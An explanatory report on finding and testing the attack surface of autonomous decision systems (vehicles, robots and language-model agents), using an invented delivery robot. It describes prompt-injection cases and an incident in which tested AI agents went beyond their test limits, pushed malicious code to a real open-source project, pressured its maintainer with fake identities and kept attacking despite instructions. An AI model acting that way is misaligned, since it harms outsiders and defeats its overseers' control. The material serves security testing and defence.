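# Finding and testing the attack surface of autonomous decision systems

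## What an autonomous decision pipeline is and why it is hard to test for attacks

An autonomous decision pipeline is a chain of parts that turns incoming signals or text into an action without a person deciding each step. Self-driving cars, drones, delivery robots and software agents built on large language models all work this way. An attacker may be able to change the action by introducing a false signal, a well-placed object or a sentence at the start of the chain. Security testers try to find where this is possible before an attacker does. They began with methods they already had: network scans, trial break-ins, automated streams of odd inputs, and laboratory equipment that feeds false signals to sensors. Testers still use all of these methods, but each needs changes before it can be used to test decisions.

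### The pipeline in a vehicle

Cars, ground robots and drones share a modular layout, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research.) The pipeline starts with sensing. Cameras record images, LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses, radar does the same with radio waves, a satellite receiver estimates position, and an inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation.

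The software then interprets the sensor data. Perception software finds the objects around the vehicle, while localisation software works out where the vehicle is. Both often rely on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate. A self-driving car must know which lane it is in, so it depends heavily on fusion and compares its readings with a detailed map. A tracker then links detections from successive frames, so that a van seen ten times in a second counts as one moving van. A prediction module extrapolates the van's path.

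Planning turns all this into a decision. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes three layers of planning: route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes, and local planning draws the exact path. Controllers convert that path into steering, throttle and braking. In the PX4 drone autopilot, the innermost control loop runs 400 times a second.

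Each stage contains many smaller programs. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and counted 50 planning sub-modules in one and 51 in the other. Of the fixes, 13.6% corrected how data flowed through the system and 6.5% corrected how modules worked together, so a tester has to look at the connections as well as the parts. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warned in *Assured Autonomy* that an autonomous system inherits the vulnerabilities of its components and may acquire new ones when engineers join them.

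### The pipeline in a language-model agent

A language-model agent runs a similar loop on text. In the reference design in *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a user supplies a goal, and a planner, which may be a language model, breaks it into steps. The model selects a tool for the next step, such as a web browser, a code interpreter, a database or an email service. The tool runs, and the agent adds the result to its context or memory. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Many agents also have a retriever, a search component that finds relevant passages in a document collection and adds them to the model's input.

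Text from outside thus enters the same context as the operator's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text that a language model reads, to make the model serve the attacker. It is direct when the attacker types to the model and indirect when the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the agent later opens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV whose hidden text tells the model to approve the candidate. David C attributes the problem to the way language models work. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it and enforces no such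 separation inside the prompt.

Attacks can do more damage when a model can use tools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. If the project's description file contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program, the assistant may do so with the user's permissions. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator and having other software validate its output before anything executes.

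### An invented delivery robot

A hypothetical delivery robot could combine both kinds of pipeline. It drives on pavements using a camera, LiDAR, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Its software modules exchange messages over an internal network, and a planner chooses its path. A language model acts as a dispatcher above these modules. It reads the notes customers attach to their orders, such as "please use the back gate", and can reroute the robot or unlock its hatch.

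An entry point is any place where data or a physical signal from outside gets into the system. The attack surface is wider. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the boundary points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. In the invented robot, it includes the sensors, the note field, the internal network, the stored map and the hatch command. Some researchers score attack surfaces with a formal metric. *What is an attack surface?*, an explainer from the internet security company Cloudflare, compares the surface to all the doors and windows of a house and distinguishes it from an attack vector, which is one method of getting in. A note with hidden instructions and a forged satellite signal would both be vectors against the invented robot.

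A vulnerability is the weakness that lets an attack vector work. It may be a programming mistake or a design choice, such as allowing the dispatcher to open the hatch based only on a note. The attack path is the sequence of errors from the entry point to the harmful action. For example, the dispatcher treats the note as an order and issues an unlock command, and the hatch opens in front of a stranger. Researchers sometimes draw such paths as error propagation graphs.

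### The older methods

A network scanner sends connection requests to a range of addresses and ports and lists the services that reply. On the invented robot, it might find a maintenance login left open by mistake, but it would not list the camera lens because the lens has no network port. Penetration testers try to break in as an attacker would, with the owner's permission, often by combining several small weaknesses. Their results depend on their skill and the time available.

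Fuzzing automates part of this work by generating or altering many inputs and checking for failures. The simplest fuzzers try inputs at random, while modern ones use feedback from each run to guide the search. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, reports that this guidance finds vulnerabilities substantially better than random exploration. The feedback is usually code coverage. Light instrumentation records which branches of the program each input triggers, and the fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new branches (*PowerFuzz*, 2026).

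The loop has five steps, which *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) sets out for a compiler fuzzer:

1. Pick a seed, meaning a known input, with preference for seeds that recently increased coverage.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Record any crash or failed check as a possible bug.
5. If the mutated input reached new code, add it to the pool of seeds.

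The loop needs a harness and an oracle. The harness is the code that sets up the part being tested, feeds it inputs and records what happens. The oracle is the rule or judge that decides whether a run counts as a failure. To fuzz the map module of the invented robot, a tester would save a real position message, write a harness that starts the module without the rest of the robot, and alter the message thousands of times. The oracle could simply check whether the module has stopped running.

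Sensor laboratories developed separately. Their researchers transmit forged satellite signals to a receiver, time laser pulses so that a LiDAR detects points where there is no object, or play sound at a motion sensor until its readings drift. These experiments show whether a false signal can corrupt a measurement, and how precisely, but the corrupted measurement must still pass through several stages before it can cause a wrong turn.

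### Harm without a crash

When a conventional program crashes, the operating system detects the crash, so a fuzzer needs almost no extra work to get an oracle, which is a way to tell that a test has failed. A harmful decision produces no such signal. If the hypothetical robot opens its hatch at the wrong door, every module still returns normally and the log records a completed command.

Bug studies give some idea of how much a crash detector would miss. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, collected 885 bugs from 80 projects in which AI agents control robot bodies. Crashes made up 18% of the symptoms and hangs 9%. Unreliable output from the AI agent accounted for 11%, and movement anomalies, such as a jittering arm, for another 9%. The rest includes display and build errors that would hurt nobody, so the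 bugs that cause no crash or hang can't all be counted as dangerous. Similarly, in *Avis* (2021), a study of drone firmware, semantic bugs, in which the program runs but does the wrong thing, made up 68% of reports. They usually had no visible symptom, yet developers resolved them without serious consequences. Sensor bugs were 20% of reports but 40% of those that brought a drone down. Both studies count accidental faults, whereas an attacker would look for the rare silent bug that does harm.

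The tester must therefore specify what counts as a wrong decision. For a fuzzer of driving software, Wan and colleagues used rules based on ordinary driving norms, under which the planner should not abandon its intended manoeuvre as long as certain objects stay off the vehicle's path. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzer for the tools that language-model agents call, uses coverage to steer the search and a separate oracle to check whether a run broke the security rules. Reaching new code is not evidence of harm, and a dangerous action may use code that the fuzzer has already run many times.

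The rule itself is easy to get wrong. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated repair of robot software, reports that a robot passed one of the benchmark's own checks by standing still, and that another check was mathematically impossible to fail.

### Valid inputs that mislead

Traditional fuzzers find many bugs with malformed data, such as a length field that is too large, a missing terminator, or a number where the parser expects a name. Developers usually fix these bugs by rejecting such input. But an attacker may be able to exploit a decision pipeline using only well-formed input, which this fix would let through.

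Wan and colleagues found a clear case in Apollo. To decide whether a lane is open, the planner starts with the lane's left and right boundaries. For each stationary obstacle, it moves the nearer boundary inward if needed to leave a safety margin of 0.4 metres beside the object. If the remaining gap is narrower than the car, 2.11 metres by default, the planner declares the lane blocked. Objects just outside the lane can also move the boundaries. One at each edge can narrow the gap by up to 0.8 metres, so a lane under 2.91 metres wide can count as blocked even when the car would fit. In simulation, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road made the vehicle stop permanently on an empty street, although the sensors had reported the boxes correctly. The researchers found nine vulnerabilities of this kind across three planning implementations, and eight of them could keep the vehicle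 from reaching its destination.

Their fuzzer had to generate inputs consistent with physics, traffic rules and what an attacker could actually do, none of which a file-format fuzzer has to consider. It could not flip bits at random, because most random changes describe objects that no one could put on a street. It also could not place a box straight ahead of the car, because stopping is the right decision in that case.

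Text makes testing harder. "Leave it with the man at the corner" is a reasonable note if the customer wrote it and an attempted theft if somebody else did. Because the wording is identical in both cases, no parser in the invented robot could tell them apart. Filtering for known bad phrases is also of limited use since, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The tester has to ask who wrote the text and what actions that person should be able to trigger with it.

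### Errors that fade or grow

An attack that fools one part of a pipeline may not change what the whole pipeline does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks in which a printed pattern on a stop sign hides it from an object detector. They filmed full-size printed signs at the roadside along the direction of travel, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controllers. The strongest attack scored 71.2% against its detector, but no attack made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

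Most of the misses came too early to matter. For one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the point where a car at 30 miles per hour must brake, and that was enough for the tracker. The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over nine distance bands and the detector in question did not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged in the same way, the clean sign went undetected about 66% of the time.

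The attacks can still be harmful. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them around the car's braking distance and the sizes at which a sign appears to the camera, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. An attack may therefore fail on the full system only because its designer did not take that system into account. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems in production cars commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it. This makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign and store it.

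The same machinery can help an attacker. A tracker that bridges a few missed frames will also bridge the gaps in a false object, and Zhang and colleagues note that this can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. In their LiDAR example, the prediction module amplifies a modest error. Faking an obstacle within five metres of a modern sensor is difficult, but faking a moving vehicle at medium range is more feasible. If the false vehicle persists over many frames, the prediction module may extrapolate its motion into a collision close to the car, and the planner then brakes hard.

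Errors also multiply among language-model agents, at least in ordinary work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that, compared with a single agent, groups of agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and groups with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These errors arose without an attacker, who would choose which error to introduce and where.

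## Setting the scope of a test: attackers, harms and safe conditions

What an attacker can do to a decision pipeline depends on their access and resources. Before running anything, a tester therefore writes down these limits and decides which of the system's actions will count as harm. The test itself also needs limits, because during several tests in 2026, AI agents acted against real people and companies that had no part in them.

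### Writing the threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, equipment and budget. Each entry should be specific enough for two testers to agree on whether an attack stays within it. "A hacker takes over the robot" is too vague to test. Two usable models for the invented delivery robot might look like this:

| | Parcel thief | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the hatch opened for someone other than the customer | Keep the robot from finishing its deliveries |
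| Access | Can place orders and write delivery notes | Can put objects down beside the route |
| Knowledge | Public help pages and the robot's replies | The planner's published source code |
| Equipment | A phone | Cardboard boxes |
| Budget | 20 orders | One afternoon |

The entries set out what the tester may try. The thief may write any note but may not touch the internal network. If the tester gave the thief a maintenance login that can open the hatch, an open hatch would prove little. The saboteur resembles the attacker Wan and colleagues considered when they stalled a simulated car by placing boxes off the road.

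The number of attempts an attacker can make can change how serious a weakness is. Suppose a certain kind of note opens the hatch on average once in 500 independent attempts. A thief with 20 orders then has about a 4% chance of at least one success, while someone who automates the ordering and sends 2,000 notes has about a 98% chance. If a report gives only the success rate per attempt, the owner has to guess which of these people to worry about.

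### How much the tester can see

The tester's knowledge of the system can differ from the attacker's. In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs and sees only what the system does. This takes little setup and works on a finished product without the maker's help, but the tester can't tell whether a failed attempt came close. If 200 notes fail to open the invented robot's hatch, the tester has learned only that those notes, and perhaps others like them, don't work. Someone who knows how the dispatcher works might write a different kind of note and succeed at once.

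Grey-box testing uses limited information from inside the running system to choose the next input. The tester might record code coverage, as modern fuzzers do, or how close the planner came to declaring the path blocked. Engineers have to add the instrumentation and check that it does not disturb the robot's timing. This makes a search that finds nothing more informative, because the tester can report which parts of the program it did and did not reach.

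White-box testers have the source code, the design documents and, for a learned model, its weights. They can work backwards from the unlock command to the inputs that influence it. This usually takes the most expert time, and the maker must agree to share the material. If a thorough white-box search finds no attack, that is some evidence that attackers who know less would also fail. It isn't proof, because a search that follows a model's gradients (the directions in which small input changes most alter its output) can get stuck where cruder trial and error succeeds. The test copy may also differ from the robot on the street. A sensible plan is to search with inside information and then repeat the promising attacks on the complete robot, using only the knowledge and access that the threat model allows.

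### Defining harm at the action

A harmful decision often doesn't crash the software, so the tester needs rules about what the robot does in the world. Three rules would cover much of what could go wrong with the robot in this example. Both the robot and the rules' thresholds are invented.

1. **It never unlocks for the wrong person.** A run fails if the hatch unlocks when the person holding the order's one-time code is not within two metres.
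2. **It never enters a closed road.** A run fails if any wheel crosses the boundary of a road on the test's closure list.
3. **It never stops without cause for more than 60 seconds.** A cause is a red crossing signal, an operator's command, or a person or object that leaves too little room to pass.

The tester should check these rules with instruments separate from the robot, such as cameras around the test site. A forged satellite signal could shift the robot's estimate of its position, and its log would then show it on a permitted pavement while it stood in a closed road. The tester should also check the causes in the third rule independently. If the tester accepted "the planner reported an obstacle" as a cause, they would miss every attack that fakes an obstacle.

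The third rule is also needed because a robot could satisfy the other two by never moving. It would never unlock for a stranger or enter a closed road, and a robot in *RoboBugBench* passed a check this way. None of the rules measures how serious a violation is, so that needs a separate score. They also don't settle cases that depend on the meaning of a text, for which testers often use an automated judge.

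A system can break a rule for reasons other than an attack. The dispatcher might open the hatch because a malicious note told it to, or because it was trying to finish a delivery faster. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on testing highly capable agents, defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits. Actions that result from prompt injection fall outside this definition because an adversary instructed them. A tester should record both kinds of failure separately, because better handling of untrusted notes would help against the thief but might not stop the dispatcher from opening the hatch to save time.

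### What standards and laws require

Car makers have a standard method for deciding which attacks deserve attention. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, calls it threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts list the assets worth protecting and the damage that would result if an attacker compromised them. They describe threat scenarios, trace possible attack paths, and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. They combine the two ratings into a risk value, and the manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

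One way to rate feasibility under the standard closely resembles a threat model. It is based on the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the product, and the window of opportunity. For the invented robot, the unlock command would be an asset and a stolen parcel would be the damage. A malicious note would be rated highly feasible because it takes a phone and a few minutes.

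UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a set of vehicle approval rules from the UN's economic commission for Europe, gives this analysis legal force in countries that apply it. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a car security company, explains that a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. According to *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*, a digest on an engineering website, authorities must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not assessed risks exhaustively, including every threat in the regulation's Annex 5, such as forged satellite positioning messages. Authorities must also test whether the documented protections work, focusing on the risks rated high.

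The quality of the tests thus depends partly on the manufacturer's risk ratings. An attack that its analysts wrongly consider infeasible may get little attention, although the authorities may also test risks that are not rated high. Parts bought from suppliers are another weak point. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, so they have to identify the risks that suppliers introduce and pass security requirements down to them, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A small pavement robot would probably fall outside the regulation, which covers cars, lorries, some trailers and light vehicles such as motorcycles, but its maker could still use the method.

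The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and the three rules above could supply such metrics. For cars, the Act leaves most of this to vehicle approval law.

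These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

### Permission and isolation

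Even a harmless-looking test can be a crime if the owner has not agreed to it. In a summary of its testing guide SP 800-115, NIST (2008) describes rules of engagement, the detailed constraints that the parties settle before a security test starts, and the guide includes a template for them. Rolling Thunder Security, in notes on the guide, lists the main planning steps as naming the systems in scope and those off limits, getting written authorisation from the system's owner, and agreeing the timing with operations staff.

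Testing the invented robot would require written permission from more than one company. Its operator owns the robot, but another company may run the language model and a third may host the order database. In sensor tests, a forged satellite signal can mislead any receiver within range, so the tester would have to feed it through a cable or work inside a shielded room. Tests of the dispatcher can use invented customers and orders, and the test passwords should not work outside the test.

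Testers also have to check that the isolation works. In a series of tests that Anthropic investigated, its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A tester could have caught this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before starting.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

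In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The agents could download tools from the internet, as a human attacker could. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

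In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected Mythos 5 runs out of 43. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

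No agent broke out of its sandbox, the environment that isolates a test from other systems. The sandbox protected AISI's own network, but the permitted internet connection left everyone else exposed. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It also had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, a faulty task description made it appear that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went outside the test's limits in runs where they had the information they needed.

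A clearer instruction would probably have helped, but it would not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such a ban in the main instructions, where it might work better. Even so, a tester could not treat a barrier that failed in 12% of runs as containment.

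Relying on a better-behaved model is not safe either. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while four of the others did so in 1% or less. But the newer Anthropic models, which had low rates, also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may not show the same restraint in ordinary work. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the harm, which suggests that technical barriers prevented many of its attacks.

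AISI concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests. The same lesson would apply to anyone using an AI agent to attack the invented robot, because an agent trying to open the hatch might write to a real customer and ask for the code.

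### Stop rules and disclosure

A stop rule sets when a test must end and who can end it. AISI halted all the runs within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American. He said the year's test incidents had different causes but shared this fault.

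The rules therefore need triggers that a person or program can detect during the run. For the invented robot, these could be a connection to an address not on an approved list, a person walking into the test area, or the loss of the robot's status signal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdown and to use short-lived passwords that they can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The US agencies recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and rechecking the containment before restarting after an incident.

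The plan should also name the people to tell if something goes wrong. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its report, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users they had contacted. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to give outsiders a way to report trouble, since the target of a stray attack may notice it first. The tester should also agree in advance with the product's maker how long it has to fix any weaknesses before the tester publishes them. If the weakness is in a bought-in LiDAR or language model, the supplier needs the report too, because other robots may use the same part.

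## Listing the ways into the system

The two threat models for the invented robot include some ways into the system, such as the note field and the pavement beside the route. A tester needs a fuller list, because the designers probably didn't protect the inputs they forgot. The tester should first list the ways into the whole system, then mark which ones each attacker can reach.

The tester should also write down what counts as an entry. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase "attack surface" and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions in the remaining works fell into six themes. Two testers using different definitions could each call their inventory of the robot complete and still disagree about whether the camera belongs in it. For a decision pipeline, it is safer to use a broad definition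 that also counts stored data an outsider can change.

### Where to look

Network discovery is usually the quickest step. The tester scans the robot from the public internet, from its Wi-Fi network and from a cable plugged into its internal network, since each position may reveal different services. Some programs open a port only while they need it, so the tester repeats the scans during a delivery and during a software update. The tester also records outgoing traffic to find out which servers the robot contacts, because their replies are inputs too.

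Scans miss anything that does not respond, so the tester also searches the source code for functions that read from a file, a network connection or a device. The start-up files show which modules run and with what settings. The resulting list can be very long. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) counted 786 message interfaces and 1,816 "parameter surfaces" in Autoware. Crash reports can help narrow the list. Each contains a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. If code appears repeatedly in users' crashes, outside activity reaches it. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) reports that in a trial on Windows 8, this method picked out 48.4% of the program files, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. However,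 a new robot would have few crash reports, and wrong decisions usually don't produce any.

The modules inside a robot also receive input from one another. Many robots use ROS 2, open-source software in which modules publish messages to named topics and other modules subscribe to them. *LLMSec-AV* (2026) warns that anyone with access to the message transport may publish to topics, call services or change parameters unless the operator sets up optional security plugins. Without those plugins, a compromised camera driver could send messages that only the planner should send. The tester should record the message graph, meaning which modules publish and subscribe to each topic, from the running robot and compare it with the design documents.

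The tester lists the sensors by walking round the machine with its parts list. For each sensor, they record every physical signal that affects it, including unintended ones, such as sound for a motion sensor. For stored maps and software updates, they record who can change them before the robot loads them. Operator links include the remote-driving console, the support dashboard and the technician's laptop. Operators also belong on the list if they act on what they see on a screen, because an attacker could use a forged alert to get someone to unlock the hatch.

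Each tool a language-model agent can use is both a way in and a way out, since its results enter the model's context and its actions affect the world. Some agents find their tools only at run time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a tool server describes its tools in ordinary language and the agent uses those descriptions to choose what to call, so a malicious server can describe a harmless tool and supply a harmful one. Testers also need to consider combinations, because a file reader and an email sender may each be harmless alone but can leak files together. If the invented dispatcher had 12 tools, there would be 66 pairs to consider.

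The last items on the list are third-party components. A software bill of materials, an inventory of the packages inside a product, covers ordinary code. Agents also depend on models, plugins, search indexes and prompt templates, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that these may come from different providers with independent update cycles. An inventory can therefore go out of date even if the robot's maker changes nothing, so it needs a date and a rule for when to repeat it.

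Part of the inventory for the invented robot might look like this:

| Entry point | Who can change it | What reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery note | Anyone who can place an order | Dispatcher |
| Satellite signal | Anyone with a transmitter in range | Positioning receiver |
| Internal messages | Any module or device on the internal network | Every subscriber to the topic |
| Stored map | Map supplier, operator's staff | Localisation software |
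| Maintenance port | Technicians with a login | Maintenance service |
| Dispatcher's memory | Anyone whose earlier text the dispatcher saved | Dispatcher, in a later session |

### Counting the ways into Windows

A team that has listed several hundred ways into a system may want to know whether the next version will be better or worse. Product teams at Microsoft asked Michael Howard, a security manager there, how much more secure their next release would be, and he found that nobody knew how to answer. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) proposed an easier measure called "attackability", which is the number of features an attacker could try, whether or not any of them has a flaw.

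He went through old vulnerabilities in Windows and identified 17 kinds of feature that attackers had used, including open network sockets, services that run with full system rights, guest accounts, and files that anyone can alter. He gave each kind a weight from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one, then added up the weighted counts to get a score. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. Installing the optional web server raised the score of Windows NT 4 from 316.9 to 597.9, but raised the score of Windows Server 2003 only to 188.8.

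Howard's group had been helping product teams reduce this kind of exposure, so the new system's lower score was no surprise. He warned that the score does not measure code quality and that a company could manipulate it by routing many functions through a single port.

Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more kinds of feature and published the weights in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. An open socket adds 1.0 to the score. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as an administrator, for a maximum of 2.1. As a check, they applied Microsoft's security checklists to Windows NT 4 with its web server, and the score fell from 598.3 to 395.4. Machines locked down this way had also escaped the Code Red worm, which fits the metric, although one worm is weak evidence.

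They advised against relying on the total. If open sockets and weak accounts carried equal weight, a system with ten open sockets and no weak accounts would get the same score as one with ten weak accounts and no open sockets, yet the two would need different repairs. They also called comparing Windows with Linux a big mistake, because the lists of features and the threat models would differ. An owner could compare the invented robot before and after an update, but comparing it with a warehouse drone would mean little for the same reason.

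### Methods, channels and untrusted data

Howard's list depended on the history of attacks on Windows, and a new kind of robot has no such history. Wing later helped Pratyusa Manadhata to develop a version that does without one. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, define the attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of methods, meaning the functions through which data enters or leaves the system.
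- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, that an attacker can use to connect to it.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, meaning stored data, such as files, that the system and an attacker can both use.

Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort of reaching it. If d stands for damage potential and e for effort, the measurement is

⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

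with one sum over the methods, one over the channels and one over the data items. The three sums stay separate, which avoids adding up files and sockets. "Effort" has a narrow meaning here. It is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the item, and it does not include the skill or equipment that the attack itself takes. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes it over inherits them.

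Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers that use the IMAP protocol and two file servers that use FTP. They gave a method running with full administrator ("root") rights a damage value of 5 and one running with an ordinary user's rights a 3. Effort was 1 if the attacker needed no login and 3 if they needed an ordinary one. A root method open to strangers thus contributed 5/1 = 5, while the same method behind a login contributed 5/3, or about 1.7. They reported these results:

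| Server | Methods | Channels | Untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (IMAP) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (IMAP) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (FTP) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (FTP) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of the method scores contain arithmetic errors. The printed terms for Courier sum to 473.67, and the published counts for ProFTPD give 322.0, but neither correction changes a ranking. No mail server has the lowest score on all three measures. An administrator worried about attackers gaining control of the machine would choose Cyrus for its smaller method score, while one who wants fewer open channels would choose Courier.

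To check their assumptions, the researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure, 85% agreed about data, and 70% agreed that the damage-to-effort ratio was a sign of likely attack. Only 45% agreed that a channel's protocol indicates how much damage it allows. Some of those who disagreed said that the damage depends on the code that processes the incoming data. This seems right for a decision pipeline, where the same text field can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the model behind it can do.

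The team also drew 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft tended to rate flaws as more severe when the method had higher privileges or needed fewer access rights. These checks support the metric's components. The researchers left comparing a server's scores with real attacks on it for future work.

### How much the numbers depend on judgement

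The values 5, 3 and 1 came from the researchers' knowledge of the servers. In a sensitivity analysis, they varied the gaps between neighbouring privilege levels and between neighbouring access levels from 1 to 20, and recalculated the method scores. Courier scored higher than Cyrus at almost every setting, because it has over 50% more entry and exit points. The FTP servers have closer numbers of these points, and their ranking depended on the gaps. Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface, by 444.6 to 349.7, with a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, but ProFTPD did, by 1,785.3 to 1,672.1, when the privilege gap was 17 and the access gap was 6.

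Manadhata and colleagues recommend a medium gap for privilege and a medium or high gap for access, so that both factors influence the result. Choosing the gaps this way can't show that the resulting order is correct.

The invented robot makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a tester scores three of its channels, rating damage by the worst action each could cause:

- Customer notes get 3 for damage and 1 for effort, since anyone can order, which gives 3.0.
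- Satellite positioning gets 4 for damage and 2 for effort, which gives 2.0.
- The maintenance port gets 5 for damage and 5 for effort, because it needs a technician's login, which gives 1.0.

The total is 6.0. If the operator accepts notes only from customers with a verified address, the tester might raise the effort for notes to 3, which lowers the score for notes to 1.0 and the total to 4.0. Closing the maintenance port instead would lower the total only to 5.0, even though the port allows the most damage.

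That advice depends on the accuracy of the ratings. If the tester discovers that the port still accepts its factory password, the effort drops to 1 and the port alone scores 5.0, so closing it halves the new total of 10.0. A team can easily miss a fact like this while arguing over whether satellite positioning deserves a 2 or a 3. The ratings should therefore come with reasons that someone else can check, and the tester should try a few other plausible values to see whether the priorities change.

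### What the sum leaves out

Manadhata and colleagues consider only attacks in which someone sends data to the system or receives data from it. This excludes side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing or power use. If the robot's radio traffic rose just before it opened its hatch, a thief could learn when to approach without using any of the three channels above.

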